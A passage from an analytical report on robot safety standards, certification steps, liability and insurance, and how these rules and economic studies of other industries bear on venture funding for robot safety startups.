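Two days later the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard. It deals mainly with emotional dependence and privacy, but would also require a tamper-proof identifier for each robot and define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 9 December and that the rules are not yet in force. Robot makers' own software teams would do most of this work. A reliable identifier could help investigators trace a robot after an accident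 and so improve accident records.

### The technical standards

A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A factory may refuse a robot that doesn't meet the usual standards, so standards can create demand for safety even without a law.

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its two parts cover the robot and its installation in a workplace. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, including limits on contact force and pressure, and added cybersecurity requirements. The standard supports a market for established certifiers, force-measuring equipment and approved simulations such as those from Safetics.

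ISO 25785-1 is a draft standard for robots that must actively balance. It is being written because the older rules were meant for arms bolted to the floor, as Venture Forward Capital notes. A startup that develops a controlled stop for humanoids before the standard is final may have to redesign its product to fit the finished text. A large robot maker can spread that risk over its other work and may have engineers on the committee writing the standard.

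UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products, especially self-driving vehicles. The developer has to build a safety case and keep checking its assumptions while the product is in use, but the standard sets no minimum number of test miles. For example, if one assumption is that cameras detect a pedestrian at 50 metres in rain, the developer has to notice when they stop doing so. The standard calls for independent assessment but does not require a certificate from an outside body. Developers do much of the work in-house, though other companies can sell them test coverage records or tools for maintaining safety cases.

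### A humanoid's route to a factory

Agility is working towards certification of Digit under IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, according to Venture Forward Capital. The steps below show what EU law would require if a company sold a robot like Digit to a German factory in spring 2027.

1. **Risk assessment.** The manufacturer lists the hazards over the robot's lifetime, including falls, foreseeable misuse and any planned changes in learned behaviour. It has to remove a hazard where it can before adding protective devices. This is mostly in-house work, sometimes with a consultant.

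2. **Choice of safety functions.** Engineers decide how the robot will detect a person and stop. The regulation normally requires the machine to cut power to its motors after a stop, but allows a powered stop where operation requires it, provided the machine monitors and holds the position. A standing humanoid would need that exception. Its emergency stop must also avoid creating new risks, such as a fall.

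3. **Parts.** This is the most direct opening for a startup. RPTU's *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a German university research project, divides the work among several partners. Nexcobot of Taiwan is developing a safety computer intended for the highest grade of ISO 13849, and Synapticon is developing control of the robot's movements. Botfellows, a startup that grew out of a Fraunhofer research institute, is developing 360-degree detection of people, one grade lower.

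4. **Tests.** The team causes faults on purpose, measures stopping distances and checks what happens when the robot loses its balance. Companies such as Antioch could sell simulated tests, though the team would still need physical measurements.

5. **Safety case and technical file.** The manufacturer assembles both from the results of the earlier steps. Another Fraunhofer institute is developing this part of the RPTU project, along with a certification procedure. A startup could sell software that shows which claims lose their support when a test fails.

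6. **Outside examination.** If a learned system performs a safety function, a notified body must act. It can examine the design and issue a certificate, after which the manufacturer makes sure that every robot matches it. It can instead approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine each robot separately. The examination covers only the learned safety system, so the rest of the robot does not need one for that reason.

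7. **Declaration and sale.** The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible, and adds the CE mark required for sale in the EU. The notified body's number appears beside the mark if it took part.

8. **Installation and updates.** The installer assesses the robot together with its tools, workspace and neighbouring machines. An unplanned change that adds a danger and requires new protection can count as a substantial modification, and whoever makes it then takes on the manufacturer's duties. Software that checks each update could bring a startup repeat sales, while steps 1 to 5 may produce only one sale for each robot model.

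NVIDIA's inspection laboratory cannot replace the notified body in step 6. The balance controller is the hardest part of the robot to classify. If the robot protects people by standing still and a learned controller keeps it upright, that controller arguably performs a safety function. If "self-evolving" is read broadly, a notified body would then have to examine the controller, whose failure rate nobody has established.

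### Who is liable

If a humanoid robot knocks down a warehouse worker because its detection software missed her, the warehouse operator may have installed the robot badly, the robot maker may have chosen unsuitable software, or the software supplier may have trained it on too few images of people crouching. Venture Forward Capital points out that contracts can divide these duties in advance but do not settle who caused a particular accident.

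In most American states, her employer's insurance would compensate the worker, and she could not normally sue the employer. She could sue the robot maker, which might then try to recover the money from its software supplier. If that supplier is a startup that has raised $13 million, it cannot pay a $20 million judgment. A cautious robot maker will therefore ask the startup for proof of insurance or buy from a large, established supplier. Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if no one proves it was careless, gives robot makers more reason to buy safety tools but may steer them away from startups.

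The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a victim claim from the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the machine. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. This makes good records more valuable, since a company without them will struggle to rebut the presumption. A robot maker may agree by contract not to recover its losses from a small software supplier, which shifts some of the risk from the startup to the robot maker.

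Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Ohio, a bill described in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations* would make the vehicle's owner responsible for traffic violations and require ride companies to carry $1 million in insurance. Mike Maillis, an injury lawyer, argues that victims would still have to prove a design flaw, and wants the owner or manufacturer to be automatically liable. Perlo and colleagues also call for clearer liability rules, together with compulsory testing and certification for AI-controlled robots. Testing bodies would gain the most certain income from compulsory certification.

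### Insurance

Ordinary business insurance may not cover an accident caused by AI. Venture Forward Capital reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and that regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests. The fund also claims that most general liability policies now contain such an exclusion, but gives no count. If a warehouse's policy has this exclusion, the warehouse may have to pay the costs itself when a robot breaks a visiting driver's leg.

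Insurers have begun to sell policies that fill the gap. Axis covers injuries and property damage when a robot's AI misjudges its route or surroundings, as well as damage from a cyberattack that takes over the controls. It also covers lost production after a faulty update or sensor failure, even if nothing breaks. The company that installed the robot can claim when the fault was in another company's sensor. Relm sells extra cover on top of a customer's existing policies.

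Other contracts address how liability is split. The broker Marsh and Apollo's ibott unit arranged one master policy for Uber that covers hardware makers, fleet operators and vehicle manufacturers, which leaves them less to dispute after a crash. Mosaic and Munich Re insure against financial losses when an AI model performs worse than its supplier promised. A young safety company could use such cover to offer customers a guarantee it could not back with its own money.

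Insurers set prices from past claims, and robots have produced few. Suppose claims average $1 million and one insurer has a longer claims record than another.

| | 1,000 robot-years, no claims | 10,000 robot-years, five claims |
|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible claim rate (95 percent confidence) | 3 per 1,000 robot-years | about 1.05 per 1,000 robot-years |
| Cost to allow for, per robot per year | $3,000 | $1,050 |
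| Saving if a safety tool halves the rate | $1,500 | $525 |

The insurer with the longer record can charge about a third as much as the one with the shorter record, even though it has paid five claims and the other has paid none. A discount therefore comes closest to covering the hypothetical $2,000 fee for a safety tool when the record is short and the premium is higher. But an insurer with few claims has little evidence that the tool halves them. Neither Axis nor Relm is known to offer a discount for a particular tool.

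Cyber insurers also had little history to work from. Lucy Pilko of the insurer AXA XL, quoted by Venture Forward Capital, says that underwriters in that position rely heavily on technology and security assessments. Robot insurers could similarly ask for a certified stop function or a log of near misses. The EU's Machinery Regulation makes decision records compulsory, but these may not help insurers much because the regulation provides for them only to prove compliance to the authorities. An insurer would probably need the customer to agree to a separate log, which a startup could sell.

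Shared faults also raise the price of insurance. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that a flaw in one widely used AI model could affect every business that runs it at once. An insurer with 10,000 customers whose robots share a model has to keep more money in reserve than an insurer with the same number of customers whose accidents are unrelated. Insurers therefore have a reason to prefer a stop system that runs on separate software from another supplier. This may be the best insurance argument for an independent safety product.

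Boop, the robot insurance startup, has to price its policies from the same limited record. New insurance companies often earn a commission by selling policies that an established insurer backs. If Boop did this for 10,000 robots at $3,000 each and kept a fifth of the premiums, it would earn $6 million a year.

### Funding before and after the rules

| Event | Known funding around that time |
|---|---|
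| EU adopts the Machinery Regulation, June 2023 | Veo sells its assets for $8.7 million in 2024; FORT raises $18.9 million in 2025 |
| Britain passes the Automated Vehicles Act, May 2024 | Wayve, a London developer of self-driving software, announces $1.05 billion the same month |
| ISO publishes the new ISO 10218, early 2025 | FORT and Antioch raise $23.15 million during the year, while funding for all robotics doubles |
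| SELF DRIVE Act advances in committee, February 2026 | Waymo's $16 billion round falls in the same half-year, with no known round for a safety company that sells mainly to robotaxi operators |
| EU postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties, July 2026 | FORT agrees to its stock-market listing in August and receives about $20 million more in commitments in October |
| China publishes its draft plan for humanoid standards, August 2026 | Chinese robot startups had already raised $13.8 billion in the first half of the year |

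No rule in the table has a clear effect on funding for safety tools. Veo sold the kind of device that the Machinery Regulation singles out for checking, but it failed between the law's adoption and the date it began to apply. FORT did well after the EU delay, but its stop buttons never depended on the AI Act. The insurance exclusions and new policies are too recent, and funding rounds for safety tools too few, to show whether insurance affects funding.

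Investors also anticipate rules, so funding can shift before they take effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act delay in November 2025, eight months before the delay took effect. A more convincing test would compare startups that a deadline directly affects with similar startups that it doesn't. The Machinery Regulation will make such a comparison possible from January 2027 if investors start to treat machine-learned person detectors, which may need assessment by a notified body, differently from conventional light curtains and stop buttons.

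## Economic theory and studies of other industries

After newspapers reported in 2009 that American hospitals had given patients radiation overdoses, patents on safety features for scanners roughly doubled. After injured patients sued a company that had supplied plastic for jaw implants, patents on other implants fell by more than a third compared with other medical devices. Accidents and lawsuits can therefore increase or reduce safety work. The known funding rounds for robot safety tools are too few to show which will happen in robotics.

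### Why a market may buy too little safety

Robot accidents often hurt people who neither bought nor sold the robot. Suppose a delivery company can pay $2,000 a year per robot for a system that would prevent $3,000 worth of injuries to pedestrians. Buying it would benefit society by $1,000, but a company that never pays for the injuries would lose $2,000. Liability gives the company a reason to buy the system by making it pay for the injuries. If only a third of the injured people claim, though, the system saves the company only $1,000, which is less than its price. Contracts help in a factory, where workers can bargain for safer machines or higher pay and the employer pays for injury insurance, but pedestrians have no contract with the owner of a passing robot.

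Buyers also struggle to judge safety. A demonstration won't distinguish a robot that fails to stop once in a thousand attempts from one that fails once in a million. If the two sell for the same price, the maker of the safer one cannot recover its extra cost. A certificate can show buyers which robot is safer, and a maker that expects to sell for many years has a reputation to protect. But *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites theoretical work in which fierce competition weakens the incentive to protect a reputation.

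A company's reputation can also suffer from another company's accident. Galasso and Luo (2019) explain in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* that a few deaths can change people's view of a new technology such as driverless cars, because people have little other information about it, while the same number would hardly affect their view of a familiar product. A careful humanoid maker could therefore lose sales because of a careless rival, and the rival would benefit from the careful maker's clean record.

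The remaining problem is that a small company may be unable to pay for the damage it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this with *x* as the cost of precautions, *p(x)* as the chance of an accident with those precautions, and *l* as the harm. Society does best when *x + p(x)l* is as small as possible. A company whose assets *y* are worth less than *l* can lose only *y*, so if it cares only about its average cost, it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead.

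The table applies this to an invented robot maker whose robots could cause one $20 million accident a year. The chance of that accident is 5 percent without precautions and 2 percent with stop buttons, which cost $100,000. Adding a system that tracks people lowers the chance to 0.5 percent and raises the total cost to $300,000.

| Company's assets | No precautions | Stop buttons | Stop buttons and tracking | Cheapest choice |
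|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $100,000 | $140,000 | $310,000 | No precautions |
| $5 million | $250,000 | $200,000 | $325,000 | Stop buttons |
| $12 million | $600,000 | $340,000 | $360,000 | Stop buttons |
| $20 million | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | Both |

Only the company with $20 million makes the choice best for society. The table is based on strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. If a court required both precautions, the company with $12 million would buy them for $300,000, because its cheapest alternative costs $340,000, but the two smaller companies still would not.

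Robot companies differ in how much they could pay in damages. A well-funded maker such as Figure AI could pay for a $20 million accident, while a small firm that installs robots could not. Almost no startup could pay if one flaw caused injuries across thousands of machines. Losing permits, as Cruise did, can also hurt a company that has little money to lose in court.

Shavell's model also leaves out the fact that a company's spending on precautions leaves less money to compensate victims. That reduction can lead the company to spend too much on safety. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this cannot happen with precautions that only make accidents less severe. If that is right, a nearly bankrupt robot maker might overspend on sensors that prevent collisions, but not on padding that softens them.

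### What insurance and other remedies can do

Insurance lets a small company cover a large liability, but the company has less reason to buy it than a large one does. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, so 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward losses that person could not otherwise be made to pay. A government can make insurance compulsory, but a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care unless the insurer can check its precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer can do both, the company has good reason to take the right amount of care.

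An insurer can easily check that a robot has a certified stop button, but it would struggle to judge how well the maker trained a neural network, just as the insurer in Shavell's example struggles to judge how well a power company trains its nuclear operators. Compulsory insurance would therefore help sellers of safety devices and incident recorders more than companies that improve a robot's learned behaviour.

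Governments can instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep out companies with few assets. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who have less than that but would willingly pay the $100,000. In robotics, such a rule would favour large makers, which are also the most able to build their own safety systems.

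Shavell also discusses having courts make shareholders pay for the harm. Venture funds normally risk only the money they invested, so they lose much less from an accident at one of their companies than the victims may.

These theories predict too few precautions, but not necessarily too little venture funding for safety tools, because a robot maker can take precautions without buying from a startup.

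### Why venture funds prefer quick, cheap tests

Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, argue that only a narrow range of new technologies meets the needs of venture investors. Most startups fail, so investors want to find out early and cheaply which ones to stop funding. They invest in stages, and each round gives them information as well as a share of the company.

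Suppose a software idea and a sensor idea each have a one-in-ten chance of working. If either idea works, its startup will be worth $100 million after a further $10 million of investment. The software needs a $500,000 trial lasting a few months. The sensor needs $6 million and two years of development and certification before anyone knows whether it will sell.

A one-in-ten chance of $90 million is worth $9 million, so the software investor expects to gain $8.5 million after paying $500,000 for the trial. The sensor's $90 million would arrive in two years, which makes it worth $57.6 million today to a fund that wants 25 percent a year. A tenth of that is $5.76 million, less than the $6 million needed to find out whether the sensor works. The fund should therefore refuse the sensor, even though it has the same chance of success and the same final value as the software.

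In practice, safety startups can improve these odds by running trials behind a fence before certification, or by asking customers to sign orders that take effect once the certificate arrives. Venture funds also back drug companies, whose trials are slower and more expensive than certification for a stop button. But an approved drug can sell for a high price, and large drug makers regularly buy startups with promising trial results. Safety tools are also slow to test, but the startups whose tools pass have no established group of acquirers.

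Lerner and Nanda also worry that a small number of investors shape where much of the money for radical new technology goes. In a field as small as robot safety, one firm could have more than doubled the known 2025 total for safety tools with a single $25 million investment. They are also concerned that venture firms have relaxed their oversight of the companies they back. If Gruendel's allegations about Figure AI are true, closer oversight might have shown investors that the company had cut back the safety plan they liked.

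### Safer scanners after publicised overdoses

A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into detailed pictures of the body. In October 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned hospitals that a Los Angeles medical centre had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The *New York Times* then published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years. Congress held a hearing, but a bill to require certified operators never became law.

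Galasso and Luo used this publicity to test whether fear of a product changes what companies invent. For 2005 to 2015, they compared eight categories of patents on reducing radiation risk with 132 categories covering other features of the same kinds of machine. They estimate that after 2010 the publicity added about 1.78 patents a year to each safety category, a rise of about 110 percent over the roughly 1.63 expected without it.

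This comparison could exaggerate the effect if companies moved engineers from other features to safety, because patents in the comparison group would then fall. Galasso and Luo therefore tried other medical devices as comparison groups and left out companies that patented in both groups. The increase shrank to between 36 and 87 percent, depending on the test.

| What changed after the publicity | Estimated change against a comparison group |
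|---|---|
| Patents on radiation safety | Up 110 percent (36 to 87 percent in stricter tests) |
| Applications to sell new radiation-based diagnostic devices | Up 30 percent |
| Examinations using high radiation | Down about 20 percent |
| Replacement or major upgrade of CT scanners | Up 25 percent |

Doctors ordered fewer scans while hospitals bought newer scanners, which suggests that buyers were willing to pay for safety. Some improvements were simple, such as an alert when a dose passed a limit. Others relied on an imaging method that could cut the dose by up to 90 percent. Manufacturers had known about the method since the 1970s but shelved it because it needed so much computing. Early versions were slow and produced unfamiliar images, but hospitals bought them anyway. Buyers who are worried enough may accept a safer machine that performs worse in other ways.

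The largest makers gained the most. Safety patents rose by about 280 percent at the five biggest firms and 110 percent at smaller ones. The number of new entrants rose by about 35 percent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. General Electric and Siemens were the first to sell the low-dose method, in 2010, and the biggest firms' shares of the American market grew. By analogy, a publicised robot accident might bring more orders to NVIDIA or a large robot maker than to a safety startup.

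The peer-reviewed version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, published in 2021, also reports more safety technology and more new products. However, the FDA soon concluded that the scanner makers had broken no rules and that the machines were safe when used as instructed. A robot maker whose own software caused an accident would find it harder to turn the publicity into sales. Patents also measure inventions, not funding, so the result is better evidence of where safety work would happen than of how much venture money would follow.

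### Fewer implants after lawsuits reached a supplier

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants in the 1980s. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $61,000 a lawsuit.

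DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and several other large suppliers left the market. About 60 percent of suppliers in an industry survey said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how liability lawsuits affected innovation by comparing implant patents with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits. Patents on the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to patents on other devices. Applications to sell new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in their preferred test.

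The evidence points to the shortage of materials, rather than patients' fear of implants, as the cause of the fall. American implant makers lost ground to foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. The number of implant operations did not fall significantly, although the data on operations are coarse. Patenting in the plastics did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants had been a tiny part of the suppliers' sales.

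In theory, DuPont could have charged more or made implant companies promise to cover its legal costs, and some suppliers that stayed demanded such promises. Galasso and Luo suggest that writing contracts with many small customers would have cost too much relative to the sales, and that after Vitek's failure the two sides would have struggled to agree on the risk. Such a promise is also worth little from a company that may go bankrupt, so a customer's lack of assets can drive away suppliers as well as leave injured people uncompensated.

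In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected suppliers of raw materials and basic components for implants from liability, unless they helped design or make the implant or their material was itself defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting returned to its earlier position relative to other devices. It never rose above that position, so the missing inventions were probably lost, not just delayed. The law may not fully explain the recovery, because implant makers had also been finding other materials and offering suppliers better insurance. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, an illustrative figure that doesn't fully subtract the benefit of fewer failed implants. The peer-reviewed version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), again reports a large fall in implant innovation and no significant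 change in plastics.

They name robotics and AI as fields where suppliers could withdraw in the same way. The conditions are that suppliers are large and can easily do without the market, customers are small and may go bankrupt, and risks are too uncertain to divide by contract. A maker of general-purpose motors, batteries or sensors might meet the first condition if humanoid startups bought only a few thousand units. The EU's revised liability rules increase that supplier's risk by letting victims claim from component makers. Established safety suppliers such as SICK could also decide that a few sales to humanoid startups are not worth the lawsuits. Their withdrawal would leave an opening for new safety companies, but robot makers would have fewer certified parts in the meantime. NVIDIA is less likely to withdraw because it is trying to build the robot market for its chips.

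### Who pays and who can fix the machine

Galasso and Luo's scanner study measured the effect of publicity, since no liability law changed. Their reviews of earlier work include studies in which liability itself seems to have encouraged invention. One found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research, though this could be because risky industries do more research anyway. Another, by Galasso and Luo themselves, is more persuasive because it follows changes in the law. When American states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, medical device patenting fell significantly, presumably because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment.

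The implant case differed in who faced the legal risk. Doctors could choose safer devices, and manufacturers could redesign their products and charge for the improvement. DuPont could do neither, since it sold a plastic with hundreds of uses and did not design the implants. Its easiest way to reduce the risk was to stop selling the plastic for implants. Liability should therefore encourage safety tools when it falls on robot makers and operators, which can buy or build them. It may discourage the supply of parts when it falls on companies with little control over the finished robot. A safety startup would be somewhere in between, since it can improve its own detector but can't control the brakes of the robot that uses it.

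Lawsuits take time to help even when they target the right company. Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading medical-device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a group of lawsuits was active, about seven years on average, the firms being sued were about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new product in the affected category. Other firms' applications in the category also fell, but by less. Patenting did not slow, new products recovered after the lawsuits ended, and devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

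One reason for the delay is that a redesign can serve as evidence that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise caution. A robot maker facing lawsuits might hesitate to add a better stop system just when its customers most wanted one. A safety startup counting on an order for that system probably can't wait seven years, though a large company can.

Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA kept accident reports on 100 categories of medical device out of its public database. Galasso and Luo used this secrecy to show that public information significantly affects the likelihood of lawsuits. If the same holds for robots, robotaxi companies, whose crashes are publicly recorded in detail, should face more legal pressure than makers of warehouse robots, whose injury records are incomplete.

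Demand also depends on the kind of safety feature. Galasso and Luo (2023) point out in *Managing medical device liability through innovation* that features differ in how much customers will pay for them and how well they protect the company from lawsuits. A tracking system that lets a robot work faster is obviously valuable to a factory, while an incident recorder may be worth little until the factory has to defend itself in court.

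### Arguments for expecting more investment

The simplest reason to expect more spending on safety is that the number of machines is growing. Waymo had more airbag crashes as its mileage grew, even though its crash rate halved. Larger fleets also spread the cost of a certificate over more sales. FORT has announced rapid growth in units, which fits this argument, but one company's announcements are weak evidence about a whole market.

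The evidence for the effect of publicised accidents is stronger, because the scanner study compares what happened with what probably would have happened otherwise. The response can take years, since the increase in safety patents became statistically clear only in 2013. The known funding rounds for robot safety start in 2025, too late to show how investors reacted to the Cruise accident.

Legal deadlines and liability should increase demand where they fall on companies that can make robots safer. The malpractice study supports this for liability, but nobody can measure the effect of the EU's Machinery Regulation until it applies.

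The claim that customers will buy safety tools because the tools raise output has the weakest evidence. Algorized's lead investor argues this, but neither Algorized nor Veo has published a controlled comparison of output with and without its product. Veo failed even though its system was designed to reduce stoppages.

| Reason to expect more investment | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| More machines in use | Robot numbers double over several years while the number of safety rounds and the sales of safety startups stay flat |
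| Publicised accidents | Three or four years after a widely reported robot injury, buyers pay no more for safer robots and safety patents have not risen relative to other robot patents |
| Liability and legal deadlines | After January 2027, startups whose products help with the new EU checks raise no more than similar startups the rules don't affect |
| Safety that raises output | Factories that try tracking systems show no gain in output, or cancel them after the trial |

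### Arguments against expecting more investment

The objection that robot makers may do safety work in-house has the strongest support from another industry. The five biggest scanner makers increased their safety patents much more than smaller firms did. Robotics may differ because many robot makers are young and short of safety engineers. Agility, for example, buys emergency stops and communications from FORT. But robot makers can hire more engineers as they raise more money.

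Bundling has the same effect on a startup's market, though NVIDIA's Halos, the clearest example, is too new to judge.

Lerner and Nanda argue that venture capital suits only a narrow range of technologies, and by their reasoning slow certification makes safety hardware a poor fit. Antioch, which needed no certificate, won large customers within months, but it also differs from Veo in its product and market.

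The exit record also discourages investors, because Veo sold for a fraction of what it had raised and none of the large robotics acquisitions was of a safety-tool company. FORT's planned listing could change this if the merger closes and investors can sell their shares at a good price.

The effect of delaying rules is harder to assess. Customers who expect another postponement like the AI Act's have a reason to wait before buying, but none of the known funding rounds went to a startup that depended on the postponed duties.

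| Reason to expect little investment | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| In-house work | The best-funded robot makers spend a growing share of their safety budgets on independent suppliers |
| Bundling | Independent firms keep gaining sales among robot makers that already use Halos |
| Slow certification | Startups with certified hardware raise as much, and as early in their lives, as startups selling test software |
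| Few exits | Several safety-tool companies sell or list for many times what they raised, and their investors can turn the shares into cash |
| Delayed rules | Startups that depend on the postponed duties raise money and sign customers on their original schedule |
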